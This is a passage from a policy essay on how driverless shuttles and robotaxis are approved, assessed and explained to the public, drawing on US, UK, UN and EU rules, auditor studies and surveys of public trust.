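| NHTSA's assessment rule | Repeatable tests of driving competencies | In preparation; due before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 |

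Both bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although members can reintroduce them. Lawmakers had hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to the highway package, but Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicted that Congress would only extend the existing highway law and leave the negotiations to the next Congress. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House transportation committee, has said he won't start from scratch on the highway bill. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that reform groups want him to, partly because they think the bill would speed the rollout of untested vehicles.

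### For and against self-certification

Waiting for approval can lead to more injuries. At the rates in Waymo's own comparison, average drivers would have about 755 injury crashes over the 200 million miles its cars now drive in a year, and the cars would have about 135. Delaying those cars by a year would therefore lead to roughly 620 more injury crashes. Supporters of self-certification add that makers know their systems best, and the bill would leave people free to sue.

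The calculation requires a long record, which a new company doesn't have. For a newcomer, the regulator has to ask whether reading the safety case would distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Uber's crash in Tempe suggests that it sometimes would. Any reader of a safety case would have seen that emergency braking depended on one person paying attention. This is easier to see in hindsight, but a reviewer doesn't need to understand neural networks to ask what happens when the operator looks away.

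These arguments suggest different rules for different companies. A regulator could review a company's first safety case before any driverless trip, then sample its updates. The subcommittee bill has no such step. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. It also reported that other critics objected to the bill's limits on state law and to the sparse data.

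### Federal or state control

The SELF DRIVE Act would bar states from banning the sale of an automated vehicle whose maker has developed a safety case, and from requiring their own reports about the crashes in the repository. States would keep their traffic laws, registration and insurance rules, and any powers over how vehicles operate that are unrelated to design, construction or performance.

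California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving shows how hard it would be to decide which powers states keep. The ban might remain legal because it did not stop anyone from selling a car. But the state imposed it because of how the cars performed, which might put it outside those powers. Courts would probably have to decide, and an interim ruling would determine whether the cars could use the freeway in the meantime.

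Industry wants the same rules in every state. Jeff Farrah of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association asked senators for a comprehensive federal framework (Farrah (2026), in *Hit the Road, Mac*), and Honda praised the bill for establishing a single national standard, as Fox News reporter Briceno noted. They have a point, since a truck that crosses four states in a day can't sensibly run a different version of its software in each. The traditional division, in which the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states license the driver, also stops working when the vehicle drives itself.

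Opponents of national rules want local authorities to regulate local risks. In November 2026 a council committee in Washington, D.C., rejected a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis by 2028, with at most 200 per company. Members who voted no mentioned motorcades, protests and labour rights (Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The unions that fought the bill also feared for jobs, and the companies' case for national rules isn't only about safety either.

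Events in 2026 support keeping state regulators as a second check alongside NHTSA for now. After Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA over freeway construction zones, its cars again drove into a closed zone, and California then stopped them. If Congress wants to remove the states' power to do that, it should first give NHTSA the staff and the duty to read the safety cases.

### Approval in Britain and under the UN rules

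Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must get a vehicle authorised and then take responsibility for how it drives. A service with nobody on board who could take over also needs a licensed operator. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles. These principles must require, at a minimum, that authorised vehicles are as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make British roads safer overall. As with the similar standard in the UN draft, the difficult part will be specifying what evidence is acceptable.

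The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the government or falsify it, and senior managers can be liable. Under such a law, an incomplete account like Cruise's would have risked the prosecution of individuals as well as the loss of the permit. The government must also monitor authorised vehicles and publish a report on them every year. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well the system works.

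The UN forum that adopted the global rules in June 2026 wrote them in two forms. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and most of Europe. An authority there examines the safety case, audits the manufacturer's safety management and checks test results. Afterwards, the manufacturer reports on safety in service. Countries have six months to object to a new regulation, so this one could not take effect before the end of 2026. Countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the process thirty times. However, the manufacturer can also choose the authority it expects to be quickest, and safety on the shuttles' street then depends on another country's assessment of the safety case.

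The other form is a global technical regulation for countries like the US that rely on self-certification. NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft, including how it might relate to future US rules. Adoption by the UN forum would not change US law, because the US would still have to write its own rule.

### Aviation, medicine and the EU's AI Act

Aviation authorities approve designs on the assumption that engineers can trace every line of code to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working out what could replace that tracing for machine learning. It sorts applications into three levels: at level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 the two work as a team, and at level 3 the AI acts largely by itself. Its guidance so far covers levels 1 and 2. Instead of tracing code, developers supply evidence about the data, the training and the limits within which the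 model works, much as in AMLAS. EASA published its first formal proposal for comment in November 2025, so airline passengers are unlikely to depend on a level 3 system soon.

The FDA reviews most AI medical devices before sale, but the maker usually has to show only that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then publishes a summary. In 2021, Stanford researchers read the summaries of 130 AI devices and found that 126 had been evaluated only on past records, with no study that followed new patients. Only 17 summaries reported any consideration of how the device performed for different demographic groups. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a hospital choosing software has only the summary. A resident of the shuttle route would have less under the SELF DRIVE Act, which does not require anyone to publish a safety case.

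The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk uses, including risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. If AI is a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity, the provider assesses its own compliance and records the system in a national register, not the public database. For medical devices that already need an outside assessor, the same assessor also checks compliance with the AI duties. Cars and aircraft stay under their own approval laws. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a waterworks that adds AI to its dosing pumps relies on older safety law and on voluntary guidance like CISA's.

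### What an outside assessor does

An assessor first agrees with the client on what to examine, which might be the whole vehicle, one claim or only the company's procedures. The assessor then reads the documents, interviews staff, checks a sample of the evidence and lists problems for the client to fix. The assessment ends with a report or a certificate. The client normally chooses and pays the assessor.

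An assessor's choice of which recordings to check strongly affects what they find. The shuttle operator found three serious misses in 60,000 recorded approaches. Suppose its reviewers overlooked three more, all involving partly hidden people. An assessor who watches 2,000 recordings chosen at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of them, while one who watches the 2,000 recordings of partly hidden people will see all three. The targeted sample takes no more time to watch, but choosing it requires someone who knows where detectors fail.

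A certificate covers only what is within its scope. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while holding a European certificate. The certificate covered the company's quality system, but patients took it to cover the implants. PIP's assessor, TÜV Rheinland, made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected the business records or the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that assessors had no general duty to inspect either, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong.

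Calling a shuttle "independently audited" could cause the same confusion. It might mean that an assessor found a procedure for handling late detections but didn't check whether anyone followed it. Residents need to know the software version, the route and conditions, which tests the assessor repeated, and which problems remain open. The Cruise review shows how much a full report can reveal, but it examined one accident and the company's conduct afterwards, not a safety case.

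### Whether review finds faults

Failed reviews are better known than successful ones, because after a successful review the company fixes the fault before the public hears of it. The independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft missed a fire hazard, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) missed the danger in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, which contained no AI. The software relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own employees do certification work on its behalf, partly because it lacks enough specialists. In a 2016 Boeing survey, later cited by a House committee, 39% of respondents in that role perceived potential undue pressure.

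The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues reported in 2013. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

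The experiment supports having the regulator, not the operator, choose who assesses a shuttle or robotaxi. The regulator could collect the same fee from the operator to pay the assessor. It could also repeat a fifth of the checks, so that an assessor who passed five bad safety cases would escape detection only about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

Making assessors independent would not give them the skill they lack. A pollution auditor reads a number from an instrument, while the assessor of a learned detector has to notice that five images of the same woman in the same coat are not independent evidence. Few people can do this, and many of them work, or hope to work, for the companies that need assessing. An assessor with no ties to the industry may also have little experience of it. A regulator could measure skill directly by giving assessors the planted-error test suggested earlier for safety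 cases and publishing their scores.

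## What surveys and experiments show about informing the public

Even if a regulator published every safety case and assessor's report described so far, residents could still have the wrong idea of how safe the shuttles are. Companies usually want the public to trust their vehicles more. AutoSpies' *JD Power Study Says More People Are Beggining To Trust Robotaxis* (2024) reported that J.D. Power, a US market research firm, urged robotaxi companies that year to "educate and build trust with all consumers." The National Academies committee instead wants people to know the risks and benefits of safety-critical machine learning. It says it does not advocate broad public trust in the technology, and it recommends public education to prevent overconfidence.

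Researchers use the term "calibrated trust" for trust that matches the evidence. The shuttles' safety case predicts a pedestrian collision about once in 14 years. Suppose one resident believes the shuttles will never hit anyone, and another expects a collision every month. An accurate leaflet should lower the first resident's trust and raise the second's. A survey of average trust might show no change, although both residents are better informed. A leaflet that only raised trust would raise the average, but it would give the first resident less reason to be careful when crossing.

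The best argument for raising trust in driverless vehicles is that people get hurt when they reject a vehicle safer than the one they use now. Researchers at RAND estimated that introducing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. But advertising that raises trust in a safe vehicle would work just as well for a dangerous one, and the public can't tell the two apart without help.

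The committee therefore proposes a publicly funded, independent body that would regularly publish safety analyses, as similar bodies already do for crash tests. Companies would report crashes and near misses in which the system misread its surroundings. Experts would revise and randomise the test scenarios to reflect recent failures and to stop companies from designing for the test. Car buyers can compare crash-test ratings because every car hits the same barrier, but it would be harder to compare a shuttle on one route with a taxi that covers a whole city. Each rating would also need an expiry date because the software changes. Even with these limits, residents would have safety information from a source that doesn't profit from their trust.

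### What people tell pollsters

*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey that asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in one. Only 7% said extremely or very comfortable, 16% said somewhat, and 71% said not too or not at all. YouGov asked a similar question in eight countries, according to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. In Britain, 73% were fairly or very uncomfortable, compared with 63% in the US and 44% in Singapore. The US figure is eight points lower than Pew's, but the two pollsters offered different answer options, so the gap doesn't show that opinion changed.

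Both questions are about riding. Auto Express describes the British figure as discomfort with driverless cars "being allowed on UK roads", but its own table gives 73% for riding. A pedestrian on the shuttle route might refuse to ride the shuttle but not mind crossing in front of it, or the reverse. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. Polls about riding may therefore overstate how worried people on foot are, though few people had encountered a driverless car in 2018.

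News reports can also make old survey results seem current. In March 2026, KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) covered an analysis of survey responses from 4,631 US adults, more than 62% of whom would probably or definitely not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. Newsmax's *Most Americans Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) adds that the survey took place in late 2021, before robotaxis reached most of the US cities that now have them.

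The same study shows the limits of safety messages such as crash rates, which don't address economic worries. About 85% of respondents expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs, and 46% expected them to widen the income gap, while 6% expected them to narrow it. People who knew more about the technology were more willing to ride but also more likely to expect these harms. Behram Wali, who led the study, concludes that raising awareness can't by itself resolve worries about jobs.

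Question wording matters in medicine too. When Pew surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosing disease and recommending treatments. Yet 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. People may find it easier to accept AI for a single stated use, as in the second question, than in general. This somewhat supports describing each system by its intended use, as a safety case does.

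### Whether a ride changes minds

In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had not. Only about 250 respondents had ridden in one, so the 40% is uncertain by at least six points either way, but the gap is far larger than that. The rides may not have caused the gap, because people who are already comfortable are more likely to book one. Riders were 5% of the sample, so comfortable riders made up about 2% of all adults and other riders about 3%. Even if no ride had changed anyone's mind, the survey would have given the same result if comfortable people had been nine times as likely as others to take one.

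In a survey by Cox Automotive, a company that serves the car trade, 83% of riders said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved after a ride, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). This is better evidence of change, but it relies on people's memory of what they used to think, and it comes from people who were willing to ride.

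Cox's sample also differs from Pew's in robotaxi experience. According to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, 18% of Americans in the Cox study had used a robotaxi, while Pew found 5% in February. If both figures were right, about 35 million American adults would have taken their first ride within months. Waymo completed only about 1.5 million rides in California in September, including repeat trips, so most of the difference must come from the samples or the questions.

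In J.D. Power's 2024 study, confidence in riding in a fully automated vehicle was 76% among riders, 34% among non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% in the general population. The 14-point gap between the last two groups depends less on who chooses to ride, and it could come from seeing the cars every day. But companies choose their cities, and they may prefer places where people already like new technology.

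A stronger test would offer free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group and later question everyone, including those who declined. Even then, a pleasant ride would be weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule, someone who takes 100 trips without a crash can rule out only a crash risk above about 3% per trip.

Other people's opinions may matter as much as one's own experience. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) pooled answers from 17 countries and found that social influence was the strongest overall predictor of whether people intended to use conditionally automated (Level 3) cars. These cars drive themselves in some conditions but still need a human to take over. The researchers questioned people only once, so they can't tell whether the social influence came before the intention to use the cars. People who already like the cars may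 be more inclined to report that their friends approve.

### Focus groups on the language of assurance

The UK government wanted to know how the public understands the vocabulary of AI assurance. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) reports on online focus groups with 35 people, who each attended two 90-minute sessions a week apart. The first session covered AI, trust and assurance in general. In the second, participants discussed terms such as "safety testing" and "bias audit" in connection with driverless cars, personalised health care, lesson planning and unlocking a phone by face recognition.

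None of the participants had heard of "AI assurance", but they quickly understood checks on safety and security because they knew about car crash tests and financial regulators. Fairness was harder for them to understand, as most couldn't see how a computer could treat people unfairly. Those who did see it doubted that biased humans could check for it. Some participants from ethnic minorities were among the few who already knew of the risk. For the shuttles, this means that most residents would learn little from "we tested for bias" but might learn more from "our cameras recognise children later than adults".

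The terms that participants found most reassuring were not always the ones that refer to the best evidence:

| Term | How reassuring | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | High | Clear, like seat belts and airbags |
| Validation | High | Sounds official and independent |
| Risk assessment | High | Deals directly with what might go wrong |
| Performance testing | Medium | Something a company does for its own benefit |
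| Audit | Medium | Thorough, but of what? |
| Formal verification | Low | Jargon |
| Bias audit | Low | Jargon |

Formal verification scored low, even though a proof can cover cases that tests miss. Validation reassured people partly because the explanation they received mentioned an independent check, but a company can validate its own product. The researchers measured how terms sounded, so their results are useful for choosing wording but don't show whether people drew the right conclusion.

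Participants cared at least as much about who checked the AI as about how it was checked. They wanted an independent, expert body to do it, and they did not believe that a company which profits from AI would test it properly. In health care they preferred well-known organisations such as the NHS, and they wanted AI to assist doctors, not replace them. They liked certification because it meant they did not have to study the evidence themselves. But for driverless cars, many found testing and certification insufficient and wanted to see other people use the cars first.

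Thinks Insight & Strategy advise government and industry to emphasise the "who" rather than the "what". Naming the assessor would help a resident who has five seconds to read a sign, but PIP's defective breast implants had a certificate from a well-known assessor. The advice is safe only if somebody else examines the details. It also underrates the value of publishing details that few people read. The IIHS researchers could check Waymo's claims because the company published its mileage, and the check benefited residents who never opened the files.

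Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore end users, and their trust in a label depended partly on the organization behind it. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, two of which found that labels had no effect on trust. Another found that labels raised trust only for systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If that result holds generally, labels mainly increase trust in systems that deserve it less.

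### How safe people want a machine to be

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) report three studies with 4,566 people in total. In the first, they asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver whose safety record the company had measured. They moved a slider from 0% (the average accident rate) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

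Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they do. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated themselves more highly demanded more safety from self-driving cars. Some of this confidence may be justified, because a minority of drunk or reckless drivers raises the average accident rate and leaves most drivers below it. The slider also did not let anyone say they were worse than average. In the second study, respondents instead ranked themselves among all drivers, which avoids both problems, and they still overrated themselves.

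People also judged the machine more harshly than an equally safe human driver, but only at high levels of safety. There was no clear difference when both were 10% or 50% safer than average. When both were 90% safer, the odds of accepting the human driver were about 2.2 times the odds of accepting the machine among people who rated their own driving below that level. Some people seem unwilling to accept any machine that still has accidents.

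In the third study, the researchers tried to lower people's demands by correcting their inflated view of their own driving, but concluded that such biases are "stubbornly hard to overcome." They suggest that advocates may be wrong to emphasize safety so much. That may be good marketing advice, but an operator that stopped talking about safety because it didn't win customers would leave pedestrians, who aren't customers, uninformed.

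Other surveys also find that people want driverless cars to be much safer than ordinary ones. In the Cox survey, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments on FMVSS 103 and 104 for ADS* (2026) cites the organization's December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, in which 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones. According to *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, people surveyed wanted driverless cars to be as safe as trains or airliners. The paper converts this into about three deaths per 100 million hours of travel. At the American rates quoted earlier, human drivers would have about 25 fatal accidents in that time.

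Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, so they may already satisfy many people who want a "significantly safer" car. Yet most Americans remain uneasy. They may not know the figure, may not believe it because it comes from the company, or may care about something else. A poll that asks only about comfort doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

### Changing what people are told

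*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) reports an experiment in which one group received information that made automated driving seem high-risk, another received information that made it seem low-risk, and a third served as a control. The three groups trusted automated vehicles equally beforehand. Afterwards, the high-risk group trusted them less than the control group did, and the low-risk group trusted them more. Group membership explained about 43% of the variation in trust, a very large effect, although only 70 people took part. The researchers varied only the information people received, so a company that controls that information can raise trust without making a vehicle safer.

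This is also the closest evidence here on how people respond to news of an accident, but it is indirect, because a news report names a victim and competes with other news, and its effect may fade in a week or last for years. Vanessa Ton of Cox Automotive says that high-profile incidents have slowed the adoption of driverless cars, but her company's survey didn't measure their effect.

People can also respond to a warning by trusting less in general instead of adjusting to the particular fault. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), researchers told some users that an AI's stated confidence didn't match its accuracy. When the AI had been overconfident, average trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, or about one standard deviation. That drop was appropriate, but trust also fell when the AI had been underconfident, even though its answers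 were better than its stated confidence implied and 76% of users had noticed which way the error went. If a shuttle operator announced a fault in its timetable software, passengers might also trust its brakes less.

When an automated vehicle explains its decisions, a wrong explanation might be worse than none. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants received repeated wrong explanations. Their general trust in automated vehicles didn't measurably change, but afterwards they said they understood the vehicles' decisions less well. Measuring only trust would miss this effect and underestimate the danger to someone who still trusts a vehicle but can no longer predict what it will do.

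Warnings may also change what people say more than what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that divided 2,610 people among three warning labels and no label on a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. A label that only disclosed that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations. This means that a person who saw one of these warnings would trust the chatbot less than a person who saw no label about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warnings had no effect. The warnings had even less effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

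*Formal verification for robo-advisors* raises the opposite possibility, that a certificate might change how people invest without changing the trust they report. Using a chatbot or a financial adviser is very different from crossing a street, where a pedestrian has a second to decide and is not reading a label. But stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour in driving too. In Pew's survey, 60% of the people who had ridden in a driverless car did not call themselves extremely or very comfortable with it.

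### Dashboards, summaries, notices and lamps

Researchers have tested some of the channels that operators and regulators use, but not all of them on the people who matter most:

| Channel | What it can tell the public | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Data dashboard | How often vehicles crash, compared with human drivers | Accuracy of the figures; apparently little on what readers understand |
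| Summary of a safety case | Why the operator thinks the system is safe, and where it is not | Reactions to single terms, not to whole summaries |
| Certificate or label | That somebody checked something | Trust and, for chatbots, influence on users |
| Incident notice | What went wrong and what the operator changed | Effects of risk information in general |
| Marker lamp | That the automated system is driving | Drivers' reactions on the road |

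Waymo words its main claim fairly carefully, writing that the data so far show its cars making roads safer "in the places where we currently operate" and giving crash counts as well as percentages. Others tend to drop such limits and units when they repeat the claim. For example, the Los Angeles Times reported Waymo's estimate that it had avoided injuries to 841 people. Waymo's page gives 841 as the number of injury crashes avoided, and one crash can injure more than one person.

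The page also includes praise from David Zuby, chief research officer of IIHS, for Waymo's decision to publish the data. A hurried reader could mistake this for an endorsement of the cars. Waymo's comparison of its mileage with 300 human lifetimes of driving helps people picture the distance but gives them no information about risk.

Averages can mislead readers even when they come from independent researchers. The IIHS team found 68% fewer crashes overall, but Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer in Phoenix and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. A San Francisco resident who reads only the average would expect about twice the benefit measured there. A dashboard should therefore begin with the reader's own city and mark any result that, like Austin's early one, is based on few miles.

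An incident notice informs the public properly only if it includes the most serious harm. Cruise's statements after its 2023 accident did not disclose that the car had dragged the victim. The company's leaders believed they had no obligation to share anything with the press, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). A regulator could require every notice to state the most serious harm in its first sentence.

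Marker lamps are meant to inform people who will never visit a website. In October 2026 NHTSA proposed a standard for optional cyan lamps that light up when the automated system is driving. A vehicle with lamps would need at least one visible from the front, the rear and each side, at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground and no brighter than the parking lights (Jalopnik, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). Cyan avoids confusion with brake lights, turn signals, headlights and police lights (Infobae, *Carros autónomos podrían ser identificados por el color de su luz*, 2026).

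The evidence for turquoise lamps that identify automated vehicles consists mainly of what drivers say they want and whether they recognise the colour. According to Legal 500, NHTSA cites an international survey in which more than 80% of drivers wanted a lamp to identify automated vehicles. Infobae reports that Mercedes-Benz ran road trials with five vehicles in California from 2023 to 2025 to study how other drivers reacted. A trial that small can test whether people notice a turquoise light, but not whether the lamps prevent crashes once thousands of cars have them.

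Other people might also take advantage of a marked car. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes Maxim Vovenko, who warned NHTSA that drivers might cut in front of such vehicles, expecting them to give way. Pedestrians might do the same to a shuttle. This overtrust would be dangerous, because a shuttle at 30 km/h can't stop for someone who steps out 10 metres ahead. On the other hand, pedestrians who saw the lamp would know not to look for a driver's eyes or a wave.

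If the lamps are optional and only some companies fit them, a pedestrian who sees no lamp can't conclude that a person is driving. Mercedes-Benz, which supports the lamps, says that the public must first learn what they mean, according to SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*. That would be easier if every driverless vehicle had one. People would also have to learn that the lamp identifies a driverless vehicle but doesn't show how well it drives.

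### A statement for the shuttles

A public statement for the shuttles could read:

> Ten driverless shuttles use this route in daylight and at dusk, at up to 30 km/h. They do not run in the dark or on ice. We expect them to hit a pedestrian no more than once in ten years. In their first year they injured nobody, but one year is too short to prove our estimate, which rests mainly on tests. In 60,000 recorded encounters, the cameras recognised a pedestrian too late three times. A separate radar brake backs them up. The cameras miss wheelchair users more often, so shuttles slow to 15 km/h at the clinic crossing. A shuttle at full speed cannot stop in time if you step out less than 10 metres ahead of it. The city chose an outside assessor, who repeated a fifth of our tests on the current software in September. We are still fixing one problem she found: the cameras are slow to recognise people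 half hidden by parked vans. You can report a near miss to the city on 555 0100. The city publishes every report and our reply.

The statement gives a claim that could turn out to be false, the evidence for it and the conditions in which it applies. Because the focus groups cared about independence, it also includes who chose the assessor. It avoids terms such as "formal verification". Few people will read all of it at a bus stop, so a sign there could carry the sentences that affect what a pedestrian does next: when the shuttles run, the 10-metre warning and the telephone number.

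The operator could also have written this, using only true figures:

> Our shuttles have driven 365,000 km without an injury. They recognised pedestrians in time in 99.995% of 60,000 recorded encounters. In October, street cameras counted 1,500 encounters with pedestrians, and our shuttles recognised the pedestrians in all of them. In May, security experts attacked our service for 20 days and could not make a shuttle drive at anyone.

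Neither 365,000 km nor 1,500 encounters is enough to show that the shuttles are almost perfectly safe, though a reader would reasonably conclude that they are. Even 99.995% means about four serious misses a year on this route. The percentage also doesn't show the higher miss rates for wheelchair users and partly hidden people, and the operator has left out the three ways to halt a shuttle that the security experts found. The statement doesn't mention ice, darkness or the 10 metres, the facts a pedestrian most needs.

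The operator should test whether the longer, honest version works. It could show each version to a random half of a group of residents and then ask them factual questions, such as whether the shuttles run after dark, whether one can stop for a child who runs out 10 metres ahead, and how many collisions to expect in ten years. With about 390 people in each half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%. If the longer version improved the answers but lowered trust, the National Academies committee presumably would not consider it a failure.

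Reviewers could then use street cameras to count how many pedestrians step out less than 10 metres ahead of a moving shuttle before and after the signs go up. A rise would suggest that the signs had made people overconfident, even if surveys didn't show it.
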